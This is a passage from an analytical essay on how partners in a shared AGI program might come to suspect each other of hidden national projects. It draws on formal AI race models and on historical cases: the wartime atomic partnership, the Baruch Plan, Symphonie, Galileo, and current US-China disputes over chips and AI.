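Even if B inspects A's facilities, it may not be able to tell what they are for. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Nuclear technology, by contrast, requires a fairly narrow range of observable facilities. B's inspectors could walk through a hall full of chips in A and not know whether it belonged to a bank, a weather service or a rival to the shared program. Finding out would require inspections intrusive enough to reach A's military and economic secrets.

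Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival, because states can misjudge each other's abilities and intentions during that time. Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not those beliefs are correct. B may therefore leave the program, or do something worse, because it wrongly believes its partner has built a secret laboratory.

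### The spiral

Suppose A and B are both honest at the start. B has already accepted one rule and puts the chance that A has a hidden national project at 27%. A's intelligence service then learns that a foreign agency is trying to recruit people in the program. A can't reveal its source, so it closes two compartments to everyone it has not vetted for ten years, which in practice excludes all of B's engineers. B sees only the restriction, and its estimate rises to 36%.

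If B left, it would lose everything it has paid into the program. Its ministers therefore stay but set up a small AI laboratory at home, in case B has to leave later. They keep it secret because announcing it would look like the first step toward quitting, and because the members may have promised not to train advanced models outside the program. B now has a hidden national project, which it regards as insurance.

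A year later, A discovers B's laboratory. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes the general problem: "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression." How aggressive the laboratory looks to A depends on whether A understands that its own rules were frightening. Suppose A had thought there was a 10% chance that B was planning to take the program's secrets and leave. If B had that plan, it would certainly have built a laboratory. If A thinks there was only a 10% chance that a loyal B would have built one, its suspicion rises from 10% to 53%. If A realizes that a loyal but frightened B had a 50% chance of building one, its suspicion rises only to 18%.

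Jervis describes the first reaction as a failure of empathy. A state that knows its own motives are defensive assumes everyone else knows it too, so it takes any objection as proof of bad intent. He quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally did not allow for the possibility that the Soviet Union was simply afraid. Acheson said any nation claiming the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear.

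A therefore tightens the rules by limiting B's engineers to one compartment and doubling the time clearance takes. B sees this as what a host seeking an advantage would do, so it gives its laboratory at home a larger budget. A no longer expects the program to last and may now start a laboratory of its own. If it does, B's suspicion, which was false at first, becomes true. An investigator who arrived at this point would find two hidden projects and have little chance of working out who had been honest at the beginning.

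Either side could have stopped earlier, but planners often overlook the peaceful option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum that compared the results of British and Russian railway building near the Afghan border. It covered the cases where Britain built a line, Russia built one, or both did, but omitted the case where neither did.

Patience can also be a mistake. Jervis points out that British leaders, who thought misunderstanding had helped to cause the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. B can't solve the problem by giving A the benefit of the doubt, because if A is cheating, the delay gives its hidden laboratory more time to work.

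### Two models of a race

Once both states have their own laboratories, they are in a race, even if the shared program still exists in name. In two formal models, knowing each other's progress can make them less safe.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Winning with a working AI is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

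The model has three versions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, all teams know one another's capabilities as well as their own.

The third version is easy to work through for two teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by an amount Δ and has chosen safety *s*. To overtake it, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which happens at

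*s* = Δ / *e*

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, the highest level at which it can still win, and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If its lead were 1 or more, it could be perfectly safe and still win.

The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
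|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones do not, so a dangerous winner emerges only if both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, two strong teams also take risks if their capabilities are close, which makes the last column worse at high enmity and high µ. In the bottom row, where enmity is lower and µ is small, knowing both capabilities makes the race safer than knowing only one's own.

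Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They keep most of the earlier model, with two states instead of several teams, but a state's chance of winning now rises gradually with its lead. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

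e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10. In a decisive race, then, cutting a few corners can change the outcome, and under most conditions the model becomes more dangerous as *m* rises.

Information about a rival has two opposite effects in this model. If the states discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little reason to gamble and the leader has little reason to hurry. If they discover that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is stronger when decisiveness is low, so public knowledge makes the race safer. The second is stronger when decisiveness is high. In the model's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness (*m*) of 6.

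Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with historical cases. Unsupported Soviet boasts about missile production in the late 1950s helped convince the US Air Force that it was far behind. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and found that the Soviet Union had 4. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, anyone could observe it. The United States was close behind and launched its own satellite four months later, and the space race followed. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who didn't know how far it had got. Most states that could build nuclear weapons know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

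These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The authors chose one for each combination, and all four have other possible explanations. The authors also acknowledge that the space race probably carried less risk overall than many other technology races.

#### When knowing more is dangerous

According to the two models, information about a rival's progress is most likely to raise the risk when the rivals are close, dislike each other, and believe that a small lead will decide the outcome. It is uncertain whether AI is that kind of race. Emery-Xu and colleagues link decisiveness to how predictable research is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when they would finish, and spending rose enormously. The steady doubling that METR measures suggests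 that AI research has become fairly predictable too. But a predictable trend doesn't prove that a lead of a few months would be decisive. A government would act on its belief about this even if it was wrong.

The loser's laboratory also adds danger of its own. In an extension of the model, both states carry out risky tests, so the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, it spends less on safety. B's insurance laboratory would fit this description, since it would run its own experiments, perhaps with a smaller safety staff.

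Neither model lets the states make agreements, which limits what the models can show about a shared program. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust, but concede that secrecy about capabilities can hinder it. Some bargains even require both sides to know how far ahead the leader is. *The IAEA Solution*, another formal model, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is large, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the lead.

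The models also consider only how capable a rival is, whereas B's first worry is whether A has a hidden project. If inspectors could establish that there was none, B would have no reason to race. If they found a laboratory and reported that it was a month behind B's own, both governments would have a reason to cut their safety tests. A could therefore have an honest reason to let inspectors look for a laboratory but not measure how capable its AI systems are, although it would ask for the same limit if it were hiding a lead.

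## Earlier shared programs where this suspicion arose

Governments have been in B's position before. Britain was in its atomic partnership with the United States, and historians can now read what American officials wrote to one another while restricting it. The Baruch Plan and two satellite programs add cases where the partners were rivals or the secret was less valuable than an atomic bomb.

### The atomic partnership in wartime

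Britain was at first ahead of the United States, where research on an atomic bomb was slower and less organized. In July 1941 a group of British scientists, the Maud Committee, reported that a uranium bomb was practicable and explained how to build one. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British showed no enthusiasm, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, had already warned that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much he trusted his neighbor, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy."

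A year later the positions had reversed. Britain didn't have the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and in July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, advised Churchill to move the design work to America. The US Army was taking over the American effort, soon known as the Manhattan Project, and preparing to build factories. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that summer to share everything, but they didn't write it down, so the Americans in charge could be ignorant of the agreement, or pretend to be, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

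#### Restricted interchange

On December 14, 1942, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior science official, wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, to argue for cutting the British off. The next day Bush sent the vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which repeated much of Conant's wording. The report is now in the National Security Archive.

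According to the report, allies share military secrets only to win the war they are fighting together. The British had said they would build no production plants during the war, so knowledge about plants would not help them fight it. Keeping that knowledge in the United States would make secrecy easier to maintain.

Bush's committee considered stopping all exchange and, at the other extreme, sharing everything, including staff. It recommended "restricted interchange", under which a country would receive information only if it could use it immediately. For each part of the work, that meant:

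- **Separating uranium with electromagnets:** no exchange, because the British were not working on it.
- **Separating uranium by diffusion, which pushes a gas through very fine barriers:** full exchange between the American firms building the plant and the British working on the same process.
- **Plutonium, the other bomb material, and heavy water, which some reactors need to make it:** scientific results but no plant designs.
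- **Bomb design:** no exchange.

The wording was neutral between the two countries, but in practice it kept Britain from learning about the big plants. Britain had left those plants to the Americans, an arrangement that saved both allies money, and so had no immediate use for the information.

The report also gives some evidence that the security argument was sincere. It predicts that a complete break would slow the diffusion work somewhat and might mean losing a team of heavy-water specialists in Canada. Canada could also withhold heavy water and uranium ore. The report considers whether a break would be fair to the British and concludes that it would. It still does not recommend one, although it concludes that a break would protect secrets better, and it notes that the British would object strongly.

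The historian Wellerstein (2012) notes in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* that Conant and Bush also suspected the British of wanting scientific and commercial prestige after the war. Conant's letter doesn't mention this suspicion. The report to his superiors does say, in a separate passage, that atomic power could greatly influence economic relations throughout the world, and that if other nations built atomic power plants the United States must do so too. Security was a real reason for the restriction, but it was also a pretext in the sense used here, because officials left out a second reason.

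Britain made the suspicion worse by choosing Wallace Akers, from the chemical company ICI, as its negotiator. In an American message reproduced in the forum thread *America at war!*, the sender blames earlier difficulties on Akers being an industrialist and asks for a leading scientist instead.

The British objected that information flowed only one way. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, Churchill (1943) complained on February 16 that the US War Department wanted to hear about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs."

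#### Clause 4

On May 26, 1943, Churchill telegraphed Anderson that Roosevelt had agreed to resume the exchange, on the understanding that the weapon would be available for use in the current war (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). This condition addressed Conant's objection that only the current war could justify sharing.

The two leaders signed the Quebec Agreement on August 19. Its text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), commits their countries never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against others or tell others about it only by mutual consent. Clause 4 lets the US president set the terms on which the two countries deal with any industrial or commercial advantages after the war. In it, the British prime minister "expressly disclaims any interest" in those advantages beyond what the president considers fair and just.

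Clause 4 was a promise about commerce and would not have stopped a spy, so its presence suggests that the Americans feared a commercial rival as well as theft. However, Bush later recalled, in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, that he and Anderson had worked from a memorandum by Churchill, so the clause may show what the British thought the Americans feared. Wellerstein's account of Conant and Bush suggests that the British were right.

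Under Clause 4, State B also gave up a lot to reassure State A. In effect, it let A decide how much of the peacetime benefit B deserved.

The agreement also did not end the restrictions. It promised "full and effective interchange" in research but left the exchange of information about the design and operation of large plants to "ad hoc arrangements," which a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian had to approve. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took advantage of this distinction. His biographer Robert Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, writes that the agreement gave Groves just the language he needed to withhold information.

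British scientists made major contributions at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. But the Manhattan Project kept them almost entirely out of Hanford, where the plutonium plant was. James Chadwick, the physicist who had drafted the Maud report, visited Hanford once.

Conant's fear of leaks was well founded. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, was giving secrets to the Soviet Union, and Wellerstein considers him the most significant of the wartime atomic spies. This supports the stated reason but does not show that it was the only one. Nationality was also an unreliable guide to who would leak, since the American physicist Theodore Hall was spying at Los Alamos too.

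### From alliance to a British bomb

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill promised in a private memorandum that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan until both governments agreed to end it. According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government. When he died in April 1945, the responsible American officials hardly knew what the memorandum said. They had no authenticated copy, and the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy.

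President Truman made another promise that November when he signed a memorandum with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. The signatories soon found they disagreed about what this meant, as the State Department's atomic energy adviser recounts (Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*).

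Clement Attlee, by then prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was now entitled to American help in restarting it. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less readily on work that would benefit Britain. Truman replied that the agreement's wording covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it obliged the United States to help build a plutonium reactor.

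American officials objected that Britain would be too exposed in a future war to be a safe place for a reactor that made plutonium. They also worried that a new agreement might have to be registered with the United Nations, where it could upset the talks on international control. Commerce seems to have mattered less by this time, and the Americans were prepared to drop the commercial limits. A US State Department record of the negotiations shows the secretary of war, Robert Patterson, explaining that the new agreement would completely replace the old one, including clause 4, which contained those limits.

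According to *What's the Context?* (2022), on the British government's History of Government blog, the Truman administration hoped to use its nuclear monopoly as leverage with the Soviet Union. Britain was the next most likely country to build a bomb, and the administration did not think helping it was in American interests.

#### The Atomic Energy Act

In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor. It prohibited sharing nuclear information even with close allies, covered civilian as well as military secrets, and allowed the death penalty for violations.

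The original bill was milder. Brown recounts that news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the wartime laboratory in Montreal. The bill's section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information."

The Act did Britain more harm than anything Conant had proposed. But Congress had not been told about the Quebec Agreement, so it could hardly have meant to break it. In 1947 officials still had to tell the congressional committee on atomic energy that Britain had a right of consent over the use of the bomb and was receiving half of the uranium from the Congo. The public learned of the agreement later, and the entry for UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943) lists a British government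 publication of 1954.

#### The decision of January 1947

Britain was moving toward an atomic bomb before the Act, so the Act alone does not explain the British bomb. On August 28, 1945, Attlee told a small cabinet committee that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. That December, eight months before the Act, the same committee authorized a reactor to produce plutonium, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*.

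In October 1946 the two main economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, objected that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium plant. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin overruled them. He is supposed to have said that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it." The minutes are more restrained than this quotation, which comes from an official's recollection on television in 1982. Historians disagree about which meeting it belongs to.

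On January 8, 1947, Attlee and five other ministers approved work on atomic weapons under special secrecy. Dalton and Cripps were absent. According to Brown, Bevin argued at the meeting that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly." Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British program, concluded that Britain had to make its own atomic deterrent if it wanted to be sure of having one. NATO was not founded until more than two years after the meeting.

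Britain now had a hidden national project, much like the insurance laboratory that B built in the earlier example. The British public knew less about it than American officials did. The House of Commons heard about it in a brief statement on May 12, 1948, but American officials had assumed it since at least November 1947, if Bush remembered correctly in *British Plutonium Production*. He was answering Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who thought he had just discovered that Britain was working on weapons and making plutonium. Strauss was right, but Bush pointed out that Britain's own uranium request, which Strauss's colleagues already had in their files, listed two reactors for that purpose.

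Donald Maclean of the British embassy informed the joint policy committee of the weapons program. He was a Soviet agent, so Moscow presumably knew about it too.

#### How cooperation returned

Under an agreement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new uranium ore equally, and Britain accumulated far more than it could use while American plants ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947, with the British stockpile as one of its main objectives. The resulting understanding of January 7, 1948, replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right of consent but was also freed from clause 4. The United States got most of the ore, and Britain got exchanges in nine agreed areas. The Act still applied, however, and Arneson admits that the exchanges were more restrictive than Britain would have liked.

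After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, Britain asked for complete collaboration. The exposure of Fuchs in February 1950 ended the small chance of getting it. Britain tested its own bomb on October 3, 1952, and still did not get the exchange it wanted.

American policy changed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable. On October 24 President Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the law, and Congress repealed the relevant restrictions on June 30, 1958. Britain exploded its first megaton hydrogen bomb two weeks after Eisenhower's promise, too late to explain it. Britain's earlier weapons did matter, because the amended law let the United States share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own. Britain therefore benefited from having built a bomb that the United States had refused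 to help it build.

### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was still working on the Act, the United States proposed a shared program that would have included its main rival. On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to represent the country at the United Nations, proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to plants for bomb material. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. As Brown explains, the United States would scrap its bombs only after the authority was established.

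The Americans wanted controls in place before they disarmed, because a state that disarmed first would have no protection if another cheated. The Soviet government saw this order as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union would have to open its mines and factories to foreign inspectors and give up its own work on the bomb, while the Americans kept their bombs until a mostly Western-aligned body was satisfied. On June 19 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force, and work out the system of control separately.

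Each proposal asked the other side to take the biggest risk first. Jervis's remedy of many small exchanges would have been hard to apply, because giving up the existing bombs was a much bigger concession than any other.

Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. He may have meant this only as caution, but a president who wanted to keep an advantage could have written the same sentence. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that month, which did little to ease suspicion.

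The Soviet Union had its own strong motive to oppose the American plan, because Baruch's order of stages would have stopped the Soviet program before it produced a bomb. The complaint that the burdens were unequal was fair, but it was also very convenient for a state with a hidden project. Stalin had set up a crash bomb program on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and its first reactor started on December 25, 1946. A few days later the UN commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

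The plan failed. By August 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan considered the UN negotiations worthless, and two years later the Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly that both sides had been arguing about.

### Symphonie and the push for Ariane

France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites, but ran into a rule that protected another shared program, Intelsat. Intelsat, founded in 1964 by the United States and mostly allied countries, was building a worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television. Its members shared the profits, but an American company, Comsat, managed it and at first held about 61% of the votes.

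The partners had meant to launch Symphonie on a European rocket, Europa II. The rocket failed on its only flight, in November 1971, and they turned to the United States. The US government would provide a rocket if the satellites remained experimental and carried no commercial traffic. It justified the condition by citing the obligations of Intelsat's members, who had agreed to avoid significant economic harm to the common network.

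The French took this to mean that the rocket's owner could decide who was allowed to compete. Their reading has considerable support in the American record. In a policy memorandum of September 1965, the White House had told agencies to withhold help that might encourage communications satellites outside Intelsat. The White House did want to protect Intelsat, but doing so also protected the American companies that had the most to gain from its position.

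The United States had a security reason to withhold rocket designs, because a rocket that can carry a satellite can be adapted to carry a warhead. But that reason doesn't explain the ban on commercial traffic. An American crew would launch Symphonie from American soil, and the satellite's owners would learn no more about the rocket if it carried paid telephone calls.

The American advantage lay in Intelsat itself, so the condition could pay off without any hidden national project.

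European ministers approved a new rocket, later named Ariane, on July 31, 1973, with France paying most of the cost. An American rocket launched the first Symphonie satellite on December 19, 1974. France had put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket in 1965 and had wanted European independence for years before the dispute, but the dispute gave Ariane's supporters an argument that was hard to answer.

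Ariane first flew on December 24, 1979. Efforts to protect Intelsat had helped bring about the rocket, and in October 1983 it launched a satellite for Intelsat. The Europeans got ordinary commercial relations once they no longer depended on American permission.

### Galileo's encrypted service

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system. Besides the open signals that phones use, it has an encrypted service, the Public Regulated Service, for governments, police and armed forces. Two partners that had agreed to help pay for Galileo faced limits on this service.

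#### China

China joined Galileo under an agreement of October 30, 2003, and promised €200 million. The EU excluded China from the encrypted service and the program's security decisions, citing security. It had maintained an arms embargo on China since 1989. Chinese officials complained that they were being asked to pay for a project in which they had little say.

China already had a national system, BeiDou, and had launched its first two satellites in 2000. In 2006 it announced plans to expand BeiDou well beyond the original regional service. Some of the new signals would overlap with the frequencies of Galileo's encrypted signal, which could make it difficult for either side to jam the other's signal without jamming its own. China declared the global system complete on July 31, 2020.

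China had openly launched BeiDou before it joined Galileo, so its later exclusion did not prompt the project, and BeiDou's existence doesn't prove bad faith. The exclusion may have strengthened the case for making BeiDou global, but the Chinese records that could settle this are closed. The EU still had good reason to think that anything it taught China about secure navigation might end up in a competing system.

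#### Britain

Britain was a member of the EU in October 2011, when the Union adopted the rule that later excluded it. Under that rule, a non-member could use the encrypted service only after making agreements on protecting classified information and on the terms of access. Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, which would make it a non-member. In January 2018 the remaining members chose to move a backup security center from Swanwick, in southern England, to Spain.

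Britain could still ask to use Galileo's secure signal, but it also wanted its companies to keep building the secure parts of the system and its officials to keep seeing how those parts worked. The European Commission refused to allow this for a non-member. British negotiators replied in May 2018 that excluding British industry could delay Galileo by up to three years and add up to €1 billion to its cost. British ministers suspected that security was being used as a bargaining tool, and companies on the continent stood to receive the work.

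The rule's age is fairly strong evidence that nobody wrote it to hurt Britain. It is weaker evidence about the EU's motives in 2018, when the EU could have negotiated a more generous arrangement and chose not to. Officials may have wanted to protect secrets, to show that membership had privileges, or both. The internal papers that might reveal their motives are not yet public.

Britain set aside £92 million in 2018 to study a navigation system of its own. That November, Prime Minister Theresa May said that the armed forces could not depend on a system the country could not be sure of. The government dropped the project in September 2020. The trade agreement with the EU that December provided for British participation in Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation program, but left Britain outside Galileo.

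This ended so differently from 1947 partly because British forces could already use the encrypted signal of the American GPS system. Attlee's ministers had no such substitute for the atomic bomb, and they considered a much larger expense worthwhile.

### Comparing the cases

This section covers only shared programs in which a partner became suspicious. It leaves out those whose members accepted strict security without complaint, so counting the cases here can't show how often strict rules hide a search for advantage.

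With that limitation, the known hidden projects belonged to Britain and the Soviet Union, both of which objected to the rules. In none of the cases does the available evidence show that the state behind a restriction used it to help its own secret project. When that state gained, it gained openly, through its lead in the shared technology or its control of the shared institution. However, the available evidence would look the same if such a project had stayed hidden, and most of the Galileo files are still closed.

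| Case | Stated reason | Partner's reading | Evidence about motive | Separate national project | What restored cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic partnership, 1942–58 | Secrecy; Britain could not use plant knowledge during the war | The US wanted a postwar monopoly | Real fear of leaks, plus commercial suspicion and a wish to keep the lead | Britain's, begun after the war and formally approved as a weapons program in January 1947 | Ore brought limited exchanges in 1948; Sputnik and Britain's own weapons brought the full return in 1958 |
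| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Disarming before controls worked would be unsafe | The US would keep its bombs while others gave up their programs | Caution and advantage pointed the same way | The Soviet Union's, begun in secret in 1945 | Nothing; the plan failed |
| Symphonie, 1967–74 | Members must not harm Intelsat economically | The US was using its rockets to block competitors | Policy papers show a deliberate effort to discourage separate systems | No hidden one known; Ariane followed openly | An independent European rocket |
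| Galileo and China, from 2003 | Protection of an encrypted government signal | China was paying without a real say | Security concern plausible; internal records closed | BeiDou, begun openly before China joined | Nothing; China completed its own system |
| Galileo and Britain, from 2018 | Non-members may not share in the most sensitive work | The EU was using security to bargain and win contracts | The rule predates the dispute; motives in 2018 remain uncertain | A British system, announced openly and dropped in 2020 | Not restored by the 2020 trade agreement |

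## How governments read one another's AI restrictions today

The United States and China share no AI program, so neither is in B's position. But each restricts what the other can buy or learn, gives security as its reason, and accuses the other of using security as a pretext for getting ahead. Their internal papers are closed, so most of the evidence comes from officials' public statements, which are good evidence of the aims a government admits to but weaker evidence of any others it may have.

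### The Geneva talks

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and approved talks on the dangers of AI. Their delegations met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended later told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which Beijing considered an attempt to hold China back.

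Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the newspaper in May 2026 that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This is an American's account of what Chinese officials think. Sullivan also gave a more innocent explanation, that Chinese officials were less convinced than the Americans that AGI was coming and found the extreme risks abstract. Either suspicion or doubt could have produced the same behavior in Geneva.

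That November, in Peru, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which didn't require either side to give up any chips or models.

### The H20 chip

In 2025, China raised its own security concerns about American technology. Nvidia, the American chip company, had designed a weaker chip called the H20 to comply with US export rules. The US government stopped sales of the chip to China in April but reversed that decision in July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider track a chip or switch it off.

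The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. It pointed to American lawmakers who wanted location tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American experts considered tracking and remote shutdown mature technologies. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had indeed introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Bill Foster, a physicist in the House of Representatives, had announced plans for a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. On July 23, a White House plan had recommended exploring location checks.

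A location check alone does not give anyone control of a chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels about 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within that time, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. That rules out mainland China but does not reveal what the chip is computing. Foster's other idea, requiring American permission for a chip to start, would give the United States much more power, because the chip's owner would depend on the United States in the way that B depends on A for access to the weights.

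Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer argued in August that a built-in kill switch would help hackers, though the company also had sales to protect.

Chinese authorities may have had a second motive for discouraging companies from buying the H20, since steering buyers away from Nvidia would help Chinese chipmakers. A social media account linked to state television called the chip outdated as well as unsafe, and being outdated has nothing to do with backdoors. In July the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". That gave Beijing a reason to prefer domestic chips even if it believed Nvidia's denial.

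### What American officials suspect

The American suspicion closest to B's is that China is secretly trying to build AGI. Chinese officials say their country concentrates on applications such as robots and manufacturing. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that many Americans can't believe this and wonder about an AGI program "hidden in the mountains somewhere". He was describing their doubt and gave no evidence for such a program. The newspaper reports that most insiders think Beijing's instructions to its companies reflect what it really wants.

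Sheehan also notes that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion, compared with about $20 billion for leading listed Chinese AI companies. This gap makes it unlikely that a Chinese company is quietly matching OpenAI's spending. It is weaker evidence against a state-funded project, which would not appear in any share price.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of the risks. He thinks it has fallen behind because it lacks compute, as the heads of its own laboratories have complained. According to the Los Angeles Times, some Americans therefore expect Beijing to use its lag as a bargaining tactic and ask for lighter obligations. They cite China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's talks on cybersecurity, which led to agreements that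 Washington now thinks put American companies at a disadvantage.

#### Copying

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation. In April 2026 a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese actors, but did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing them. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency called the efforts "aggressive, malicious" in a joint advisory.

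ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. Developers do routinely distill their own models, but the American complaint is about distilling someone else's model without permission. If the complaint is correct, American companies have an honest reason to restrict who uses their models, whatever they think about Chinese competition.

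### Amodei's essay

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. He wanted companies to let in outside evaluators, and he wrote that setting a pace for the whole world "will require cooperation with China". He also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and urged the United States to keep restricting China's purchases of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

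The two halves are consistent if one shares Amodei's fear that an American slowdown with no limits on China might let China take the lead. He told CBS this was the toughest dilemma in his proposal. To a Chinese reader, however, the plan asks American companies to agree to a slowdown but has the US government impose one on China.

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and called on all parties to work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times was more direct. It said the essay appeared to be about global safety but was "in essence, a 'Cold War playbook'", in effect accusing Amodei of using safety as a pretext. The essay openly discussed the chip controls the newspaper objects to, so the newspaper had to guess only whether Amodei's fear of runaway AI was sincere.

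Three days later, in the same newspaper, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) collected the views of Chinese trade and telecommunications experts. They argued that Americans who wanted a slowdown and Americans who rejected a moratorium were both trying to contain China. They had some basis for this, because people on both sides of the American debate said the United States must stay ahead. But if a state that wants to contain China is equally likely to demand a slowdown or refuse one, Beijing cannot use either to judge whether it is facing such a state, and B's suspicion in the Bayesian calculation would not change.

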